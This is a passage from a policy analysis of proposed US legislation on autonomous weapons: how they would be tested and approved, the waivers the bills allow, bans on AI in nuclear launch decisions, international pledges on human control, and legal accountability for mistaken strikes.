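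The bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed gives the main role to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. The U.S. Senate text extends the review to AI that isn't part of a weapon, and requires it before prototyping if that comes before formal development. Each verification would expire after three years, which is useful because a weapon can become less reliable even if its software doesn't change. For example, if the enemy starts hiding launchers inside ordinary trucks, a recognition program that used to work well may confuse the two.

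The same bill sorts autonomous weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be. It calls these "appropriate levels of human judgment", although they are based on risk rather than on anything a person does. Both levels get the same review, whether the weapon poses almost no risk to life or a high risk.

| Text | Who approves | Notice to Congress | When the weapon needs another check | Waiver |
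|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, at each stage | None under the directive itself | After a substantial change | Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need |
| HALO Act | The same officials | Twice-yearly reports, but no notice of each approval | After a material change | None |
| Gillibrand bill | One official, plus the Secretary's certification for permitted autonomous weapons | 15 days before deployment of a new category; 30 days before fielding a permitted autonomous weapon | After three years, if Congress had to authorize the weapon | None, but notice of deployment can come up to 48 hours late |
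| Kelly bill | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Twice-yearly reports, but no notice of each approval | After a significant update or new environment | None |
| Coons-Reed bill | One under secretary | 30 days, for certain weapons without continuous monitoring | After three years | Updated legal review only |
| Slotkin bill | No new procedure | Within five days after a waiver | When a waiver expires, after at most a year | Secretary of Defense |

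### Who would do the testing

Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the NDAA would put the directive's existing review into law and add testing criteria. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that the weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that the committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June. LegiScan's *US SB4784* records that a full Senate vote to move towards debating it failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July.

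The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds, Liang reports. Congress can reject the cut. If Congress accepted both the cut and the committee's draft, the office would have more weapons to examine and a third of the money. Weapons might then wait a long time for approval, or the office might rely on data from the services that want to use them and the companies that want to sell them.

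The draft would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its commander would be the main operational test authority for them, according to a summary on a bill-tracking site, PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The command would also develop doctrine and help deploy the systems, so its commander might have to report that a drone the command was counting on had failed. The test office could still supervise these tests, but a small office would find that difficult.

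One argument for putting testers and users in the same command is that drones and jamming methods can change within weeks, and people who use drones every day may design more realistic tests than a distant office would. A law could let the command run the tests but require the independent director to certify the results, as Kelly's bill does.

None of the bills requires testers to measure whether people can supervise the weapon properly. Under the HALO Act, which comes closest, tests "may include" checking that operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the software's recommendations. If Congress changed "may" to "shall", the department would have to test whether an officer with 86 seconds per target can catch a mistake before it fielded the weapon.

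### Legal reviews in other countries

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a weapon, so a state that imports a finished drone must make its own assessment.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not a party, but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are also not parties, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires them to review new weapons. In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed a non-binding principle that repeats the duty to review for weapons with autonomous functions.

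Only about twenty states are publicly known to review new weapons regularly. The real number may be higher, because Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or even disclose that it holds reviews. No international body checks the reviews either. If a government claims that its lawyers approved a weapon, other governments therefore have no way to find out what the lawyers examined.

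A legal review also cannot replace testing, because lawyers need to know how often the loitering munition confuses a launcher with a farm truck, and in what conditions. They may conclude that the munition is lawful over open sea but not near a village. That conclusion protects civilians only if the defence ministry makes it a limit that commanders must obey.

Software makes it harder to decide when a weapon is new. Most governments that review weapons accept that a major modification requires another review, but Article 36 doesn't define "new", and an engineer can change overnight how a drone recognizes targets. The December 2025 rolling text includes a measure against systems that change their own mission parameters, which would cover a drone that learned during a flight to attack the trucks accompanying the launchers.

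That measure does less to address updates that engineers install between flights, because a human has then intervened. The directive's list of changes is more useful for these updates, because new algorithms alone can trigger another senior review. Kelly's rule would be easier to apply, because it requires retesting after every significant update, whether or not the weapon still fits its earlier approval.

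### Waivers

Commanders sometimes have good reasons not to wait for two reviews. If an enemy starts attacking a base with a new kind of drone, a weapon that could stop it may save lives now but be useless in a year. The department considers some of its own procedures too slow. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

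The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved, or the Vice Chairman, can request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require evidence that the weapon is safe. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain, but the three officials no longer have to verify that the service carried out those duties properly.

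Elissa Slotkin's bill has a much stricter waiver, but it lifts a more important rule. The Secretary of Defense could allow an autonomous weapon to use lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision. The U.S. Senate text requires the Secretary to make this decision personally. Each waiver lasts up to a year, and the Secretary can renew it for up to a year at a time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a waiver could last for decades.

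The Secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver, and that the weapon is no more likely to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" than trained human operators doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. Congress would have to receive the certification, the test results and a description of the safeguards within five days of the waiver, so a unit could use the weapon for several days before Congress heard about it.

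The bill describes the error test in two ways. The certification covers only results that conflict with the commander's intent, but the test results must also cover misidentified targets and unintended actions. The difference could matter in a case like the school in Minab. If a commander orders a strike on a building and the missile hits it, the department might call the result consistent with the commander's intent even though the building is a school. The wider wording would more clearly count the strike as an error, because somebody misidentified the target.

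Another problem is that the bill provides for waivers at the start of formal development, when the Secretary may have to certify the error rate of a weapon that has not been built. Congress could fix this by requiring the evidence only before fielding.

The Coons-Reed bill has no general waiver, but it allows the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to postpone an updated legal review during a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The text permits this "for longer than one year", which sets no upper limit, so the drafters probably meant *no* longer than one year.

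The same bill contains an exemption similar to Slotkin's waiver. A weapon that no person monitors continuously could be exempt from most of the bill's requirements if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. Congress's defence committees would then have 30 days to object, and any one of them could block the exemption. A court might strike down that power, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot give a single chamber a veto over executive decisions. The exemption is also too broad. The bill's testing rules apply only to systems covered by its general policy, which excludes exempt weapons, so the duty to test their later updates would also end.

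The HALO Act has no waiver, although parts of it read as if one existed. The Secretary must "immediately cease all use" of an existing weapon that fails the compliance check, but must then send Congress a plan that includes any justification for "continued use". Another section requires an explanation, twice a year, of why non-compliant weapons remain in the field. The department could argue that Congress must have meant to allow some exceptions. A waiver with a time limit and a clear test would be better than leaving officials to infer one from contradictory clauses.

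### Proving that a weapon errs no more often than people

Slotkin's error test could require a lot of testing if, for example, trained operators make a mistake in 2 per cent of engagements and the department wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that the munition's error rate is lower.

If the munition's true error rate were exactly 2 per cent, it would have a 98 per cent chance of getting through one trial without an error. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials would be 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or less:

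(1 − 0.02)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The munition would therefore have to complete 149 trials without an error. A weapon that errs in 2 per cent of engagements or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. If human operators were better, the test would have to be longer:

| Human error rate | Error-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
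| 2 per cent | 149 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.5 per cent | 598 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The Army could use an aircraft to carry the munition's seeker over a test range and record what the munition would have attacked, without having to destroy 149 munitions. Simulations cost even less, but they can miss the same problems that the designers missed.

A short test can also reject a good weapon. A munition that errs in 1 per cent of engagements, half the operators' rate in this example, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 149 trials without an error. If testers allowed one error in 236 trials, they would still have 95 per cent confidence, and the munition's chance of passing would rise to about 32 per cent. They would need a much larger test to approve it reliably.

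The bill doesn't specify what the error rate should be a percentage of. In the earlier farmland example, a program that mistook only 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles for launchers still raised mostly false alerts. A munition that attacked on those alerts would have a low error rate per vehicle passed but a very high error rate per attack, and the rate per attack matters more to people on the ground.

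The trials must also match the conditions in which the Army will use the munition. Suppose 15 of the 149 trials take place in fog, and the munition makes no mistakes in clear weather but errs in 10 per cent of foggy engagements. It would still have about a 21 per cent chance of passing without an error. If the Army then used it in fog, it would err five times as often as the operators, assuming they still erred 2 per cent of the time.

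Testing each condition separately avoids that problem but takes longer. Two kinds of terrain, two kinds of weather, and day and night make eight combinations, which would require 1,192 error-free trials. Testers also can't count 149 passes over the same parked truck as 149 independent trials. The calculation is even less reliable against an enemy, because errors in war are not random. Once enemy soldiers find a decoy that fools the munition, they will use it everywhere.

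The human error rate may be the hardest part to establish. If researchers watched 200 engagements and saw four mistakes, they would estimate a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 5 per cent. The munition might need 59 error-free trials if the human rate were 5 per cent, or 598 if it were 0.5 per cent. A careful tester would choose the larger number, but the bill does not specify how certain the "documented error rate" must be.

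The military may not have a reliable human error rate for many tasks. Exercises could supply one, but the department would choose the operators and the conditions. Tired officers with 86 seconds for each target would make more mistakes than rested officers with ten minutes, which would make the test easier for the weapon to pass. Congress could prevent this by requiring the comparison to use well-trained people with enough time and up-to-date information.

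## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Most American provisions on AI in weapons set conditions that the Department of Defense can meet. For nuclear launches, Elissa Slotkin's bill, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the NDAA would instead ban some uses of AI outright. Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary of Defense waive its limits on autonomous weapons, but not its ban on letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The three texts ban different uses, and none covers every use of AI that could lead to a launch.

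Only the president can order an American nuclear strike. If satellites detect heat from what may be missiles rising from Russia, officers compare the signal with radar data and brief the president, who also sees a list of possible responses, each with different targets. If the president chooses one, officers send a coded order, and crews check the codes and launch. A land-based missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and checking the warning uses up much of that time, so the president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Software could do some of the work at every stage.

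### What the verbs cover

The U.S. Senate text of Slotkin's bill forbids using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". This plainly covers software that receives the president's order and fires the missiles without a crew. It less clearly covers a program that determines an attack is under way and orders a crew to launch, because "execution" usually means carrying out a decision, and in this case people would do that. The drafters presumably meant to ban this use too.

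The committee's draft has the opposite problem. It would bar AI and autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. That clearly covers the program that orders a crew to launch, but it may not cover software that replaces the crew, because the president has already made the decision. The draft has one advantage over Slotkin's bill, which is that it covers "AI or autonomous technology", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It should therefore include an older kind of automatic trigger that isn't considered AI.

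Gillibrand's bill also bans using AI to execute a launch or for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The committee left target selection out. The effect of the extra ban depends on whether recommending a target counts as selecting it. Suppose software proposes 40 targets, and a general removes three and sends the rest to the president. The department could argue that the general selected the targets. The U.S. Senate text gives this argument some support, because it lists "target recommendation" for lethal operations separately from the "selection" of nuclear targets. But the ban covers using AI *for* selection, and here the software supplied every target on the final list.

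The bill also contradicts itself. One section lets a senior official approve high-consequence uses of AI after testing and legal review, and its list of those uses includes nuclear target selection and launch. A later section forbids using AI for either. The ban should prevail because it has no exception for approved uses, but Congress could avoid the dispute by removing nuclear target selection and launch from the list.

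The word "detonating" causes a smaller problem in both bills. A warhead's fuze can use sensor readings to determine when the warhead explodes, long after the president's decision. Both bills use the 2020 definition of AI, which might be broad enough to include such a fuze.

The table shows what the nuclear clauses alone would do.

| Use of AI | Slotkin bill | Senate committee's draft | Gillibrand bill |
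|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but may need senior approval |
| Recommending whether to respond | Allowed | Probably allowed if the president decides | Allowed, but may need senior approval |
| Choosing nuclear targets | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, though recommendations are a grey area |
| Deciding to launch | Probably banned | Banned | Probably banned |
| Launching on the president's order without a crew | Banned | Unclear | Banned |

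### Warning and advice

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missiles. None of the three bans would have helped in a case like this, because people already stood between the warning and any launch, and the danger was that they might believe the warning.

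Even an accurate warning program can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a program examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and large fires, and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, which produces about one false alarm a year. If a real attack came once a century, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false, even though the program would classify 99.99 per cent of events correctly.

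Testing such a program thoroughly would also be difficult. By the same calculation as for the loitering munition, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that there is little data for training or judging AI in nuclear command systems. Most of the trials would have to be simulations, since nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack.

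American officers look for agreement between two kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar, before they treat a warning as real. Don Beyer's bill would similarly require a second source for AI-generated targets. AI could weaken the sensor check if one program combined both feeds and gave the officers a single score.

AI-generated advice to the president raises a different concern. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that leaders with little time could receive a menu of responses devised by algorithms. A president who chose from it would make the decision, as the committee's draft requires, but might never hear about an option that the software left out. Kimball also cites the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The commander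 told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. This suggests that the military most wants the uses of AI that the bans don't cover, though it doesn't mean that AI controls any weapon.

There is a good argument for leaving warning systems out of these laws, because software that spotted missiles or dismissed false alarms sooner would give the president more time. The Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately, but warned that its speed could leave less time for deliberation, according to Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether leaders use the extra minutes to think or to act earlier. Congress could keep most of the benefit by allowing AI in warning systems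 but requiring at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on it.

The nuclear clauses also don't cover conventional weapons that might provoke a nuclear response. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) raises the possibility of autonomous weapons attacking an enemy's nuclear infrastructure. Some mobile launchers can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles, and the brigade's loitering munition probably couldn't tell which kind a launcher was carrying. If it destroyed a launcher with a nuclear missile, the enemy might think an attack on its whole nuclear force had begun.

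### What Congress has enacted

In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. It would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, with an autonomous weapon that lacks meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Congress had adopted a weaker provision the month before, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. It begins with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion, in favor of AI that could strengthen early warning networks or make planning more efficient, provided that the military takes "particular care". It then states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the validation of messages from commanders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions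 by the President".

A positive human action is something a person must do, such as turning a key. A system that would launch unless someone stopped it would therefore conflict with the policy, even if a person were watching it. The reference to validating messages could matter if an enemy used AI to imitate the president's voice.

Section 1638 is law, but it uses "should" and includes no prohibition, penalty, funding limit or duty to report. If the department automated a launch function, Congress could complain that the department had ignored national policy, but would struggle to show that it had broken an enforceable rule. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the policy as "requiring positive human action", which overstates its force. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the section, called it the country's first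 policy on AI in nuclear command in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The Biden administration had already made a similar promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, though not in a statute.

The NDAA for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed up its adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). But the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, cites no act of Congress on AI in nuclear launch decisions after section 1638. The Senate committee's ban would go further than section 1638, but it will bind the department only if the final NDAA for fiscal 2027 contains it.

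### What the nuclear powers have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own summary of the meeting. The two presidents did not sign an agreement or define human control, and their statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

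Britain, France and the United States had promised more in a joint paper in August 2022, which committed them to keeping people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, so people must take part in those tasks even if AI helps. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The new wording omits "all actions critical", so one officer reviewing the software's final briefing could arguably satisfy it.

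Russia's promise is less specific. It reported in 2026 that people have "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, which does not commit it to any particular human action before a launch. Russia also opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. Pakistan supports meaningful human control as the standard for decisions to use nuclear weapons. India has promised to keep such decisions under human control, and China has promised that people will control "all relevant weapons systems". The Arms Control Association's fact sheet lists no promise by Israel or North Korea.

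In 2023, the first version of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Kimball notes that the published text no longer contains it, so the fifty or so states that endorsed the current text made no promise about nuclear weapons by doing so.

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and orders to crews. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

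The vote on the nuclear resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea as voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. A 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons had more support, with 163 states backing it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

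The result looks odd because the resolution quotes the US-Chinese statement and the promise by Britain and France with approval. RSIS reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks beyond command systems.

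The non-nuclear states have continued to call for human control over nuclear weapons. The 75 parties to the treaty banning the weapons did so at a conference on 4 December 2026, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend.

### Why agreement was easier here, and why it is hard to check

The nuclear powers made these promises while most of their other arms control was failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that countries may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other AI or nuclear issues. By contrast, AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more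 talks* (2026) reports that Russia's opposition at November's talks on conventional autonomous weapons weakened even an agreement to keep working on rules.

One reason is that governments give up very little by promising not to let software launch nuclear weapons. Armies have a reason to let drones attack without permission, because jamming can cut them off from their operators, but leaders want nuclear missiles launched only on their order. They also don't have large numbers of launches to approve each day. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can survive an attack and respond later, so it gains little from a machine's speed.

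The argument is weaker for a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. By most accounts, it could detect signs of a nuclear attack and pass on launch orders if the leaders had been killed, but officers in a bunker still had to act.

Vague wording also made agreement easier. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control". Two governments can therefore make the same promise but build quite different systems.

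That vagueness also makes it harder to check whether they comply, but even a precise promise would be difficult to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, and Kimball thinks governments could monitor a freeze on launchers from a distance, but satellite images can't show whether a person or a program evaluates a warning. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret software, and what they learned could help an enemy disable it. A government could also install different software the day after they left. Even if inspectors saw an officer at every console, they wouldn't know whether those officers would ever reject the software's output.

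Physical safeguards may be easier to check than software. Kimball proposes that states keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. An inspector could check for a cable without reading any code, though governments would still have to allow the inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its own systems for dangers from AI. These reviews could begin sooner because they would not require foreign access, but other governments would have to trust the results. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were holding no talks on how to carry out or enforce their promises.

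## Who answers for an unlawful or mistaken attack

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators normally ask who chose the target and what that person knew. Both questions are harder to answer for an autonomous weapon, because its software may have chosen a target that no one expected it to choose. The HALO Act, Kirsten Gillibrand's bill and the Senate committee's draft of the NDAA mainly require the Department of Defense to identify responsible people and keep records. Their provisions on these weapons create no new crime or penalty for a wrongful attack, so punishment and compensation would still depend on existing law.

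### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons. On this argument, people can fairly be punished only for harm that they intended, foresaw or carelessly ignored. A weapon trained on examples may attack something that its designers, commander and operator neither wanted nor expected. The weapon cannot be guilty, because it doesn't understand wrongdoing and punishing it would be pointless. So people may die wrongfully with nobody to blame. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a war can be just only if somebody can take responsibility for the deaths in it.

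One reply is that war already includes deaths like these. A missile with a faulty fin can hit a house, and the law treats this as an accident if the makers and crew took proper care. Sparrow's supporters can answer that the missile malfunctioned, whereas an autonomous weapon may kill the wrong people even when every part works as designed.

Critics of the argument also point out that people can foresee that a weapon may behave unpredictably. An officer who sends a munition over a busy road without knowing how it responds to buses has knowingly taken a risk, even if the attack on a particular bus is a surprise. Engineers, testers and the officials who approve weapons have duties too, and if a weapon does something wholly unexpected, one of them has often neglected theirs. Somebody is therefore at fault in most cases, but carelessness is a lesser fault than intending to kill civilians, and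 the most serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge.

Several people may also share the fault for an attack, and a court might convict none of them if each made only a small mistake. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) notes that people remain legally responsible for military operations that use AI, but that determining who is responsible becomes harder when bad data, wrong outputs, operator error and poor oversight combine. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) attributes new problems of transparency and accountability partly to the technical design of AI systems.

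The opposite danger is that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who has 86 seconds to approve each target is clearly at risk of this.

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the UN experts' group, told Reuters that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, according to ThePrint. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, sees the American bills as a response to worries about accountability. In a Small Wars Journal article (2026), he said that people feared the United States could be "legally and ethically exposed" if a system killed civilians without a clear human decision-maker.

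### Individual criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. Generally, the accused must want the result or know that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty, so knowing that a munition might hit civilians is probably not enough.

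The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A reckless commander knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Under that standard, a court could convict a commander who read a report that a munition often misidentifies buses as troop carriers and sent it over a busy road anyway. A commander who should have read the report but didn't would be negligent, which is generally not enough for a war crime.

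The ICC would also struggle to try many of the people involved. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, and the court can usually try their citizens only for crimes on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction.

### Command and state responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Some courts instead ask whether the superior had reason to know, which is a slightly narrower standard. The doctrine covers a general who hears that a subordinate officer deliberately set a munition to attack civilians and does nothing.

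Command responsibility doesn't work well if the officer made an honest mistake. The officer may not have committed a crime, and a munition can't commit one, so there may be no crime for which the general could be responsible. Some lawyers have suggested treating the weapon as if it were a subordinate. A simpler change would be to punish commanders for using a weapon recklessly, whether or not anyone below them committed a crime.

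A state, by contrast, answers for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual is guilty. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, requires a state that breaks the rules of land warfare to pay compensation "if the case demands". In principle, this closes much of the gap in responsibility, since a government cannot escape responsibility by showing that software chose the target. But the state is responsible only if the attack broke a rule. On the usual view, a commander who took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake did not break the law, so the state did not break it either.

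A state's responsibility for an unlawful attack is hard to enforce. Victims generally cannot sue a foreign state over its acts of war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the United States to that court after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The families waited almost eight years and depended on a government willing to pursue the claim.

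### US military law and suits against contractors

The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, covers more kinds of fault than the ICC does. Under the code, murder includes killing through an inherently dangerous act that shows "wanton disregard of human life". Involuntary manslaughter requires culpable negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. A service member can also commit dereliction of duty through simple neglect. Civilian federal courts can also try war crimes, but the murder clause of the War Crimes Act does not cover collateral deaths in a lawful attack.

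Prosecutors rarely use these powers after mistaken strikes. In October 2015, an American aircraft crew looking for a different building attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged nobody with a crime. US Central Command said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. No autonomous weapon was involved, so many of the reasons that wrongful deaths don't lead to convictions predate AI.

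Suing the manufacturer is no easier. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), because American law bars claims against the government that arise from combat and the court applied the same protection to the companies. Other courts have since disagreed about how far that protection extends. Contractors have another defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

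The defence in *Boyle* could be hard to apply to AI. A specification may require a program to recognize launchers with 95 per cent accuracy, but it does not describe how the program will classify every bus, so a court might doubt that the government approved the feature that killed people. The government could also sue a company that lied about its test results, though any money would normally go to the government rather than the victims.

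### The designated commander

For each engagement or class of engagements, the HALO Act would require the department to name in advance one officer who is accountable under military and international law. That officer would be accountable regardless of how much AI contributed to the choice of target.

The weakness is that this officer may not be the one who approved the targets. The designated commander must be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, and under the U.S. Senate text that authority can be "operational or administrative". If a colonel approves a munition's target set, the operational chain continues up to a division commander and eventually to the four-star officer in charge of a region. Administrative authority, which covers matters such as training and equipment, may belong to another general who had no part in the mission. On a literal reading, the department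 would have to name one of these generals rather than the colonel.

The department could argue for a narrower reading, in which the definition covers only officers who command the weapon from day to day. That would probably mean the colonel or somebody close. It would also better fit another clause, which requires the department to copy the chain of command it uses for operations without AI. But the definition doesn't mention day-to-day command, and Congress should not leave such a basic point open to argument.

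There is a case for naming a senior officer, because a general decides how many analysts check targets and how quickly they must work, and a colonel cannot fix a shortage of analysts or time. After a strike like the one in Minab, an inquiry that looked only at the last person to approve the target would miss those decisions. But a general who never saw the target set would have a good defence in court, because being named as accountable does not prove the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. The designation might support a charge of dereliction if the general ignored the duties that the bill attaches to it. It would be clearer to name the officer who approved the targets, area and time limit, and to require a separate review of the decisions made above that officer.

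Gillibrand's bill is more flexible. It requires an identified decision-maker "or accountable chain of decision-makers" whose authority matches the risk. Decision-makers must have training, access to the relevant information, and the "practical ability" to pause or stop the system. That last requirement reduces the danger of a moral crumple zone, because the department could not name an operator who had no real control. However, this requirement applies only "as appropriate to the application".

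The notice that Gillibrand's bill requires must also identify "the accountable human decision-makers and operators". But the department sends it only once for each category of applications, before its first deployment. Officers change posts every two or three years, so the people named in the notice may have left by the time of a wrongful strike. An investigator would need a separate record of who was in charge that day.

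The Senate committee's draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability to understand, supervise and stop a weapon, and to make sure that its use is lawful. The definition covers what a commander can do before an attack but doesn't address what happens to the commander afterwards. Another section, as Just Security describes it, would require the department to write its own regulations to keep force under "a clear, accountable human chain of command".

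### Records, failures and near misses

The HALO Act and the committee's draft would require the department to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough for a review after an attack. The committee's draft would require this only "to the maximum extent practicable". Gillibrand's bill calls for logs that can support an investigation, but doesn't list what they must contain.

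"Decision logic" is the hardest of these to record. A modern recognition program has millions of numerical settings, and a list of them would not show a court why the program mistook a bus for a troop carrier. The department could save the image, the label, the score and the exact version of the software, so that engineers could run the same image again. A loitering munition usually destroys itself in the attack, along with any data on board. If jamming has cut its radio link, investigators may have only a copy of the software and the orders it received before launch. Just Security criticizes the bills for giving little guidance on which records the department must keep to reconstruct a decision or explain it to the victims.

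The committee's draft would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Like Kelly's incident register, it would include cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The HALO Act's repository covers incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, but the bill doesn't mention near misses. This omission is significant because near misses are probably more common than wrongful strikes and can reveal the same faults before anyone dies.

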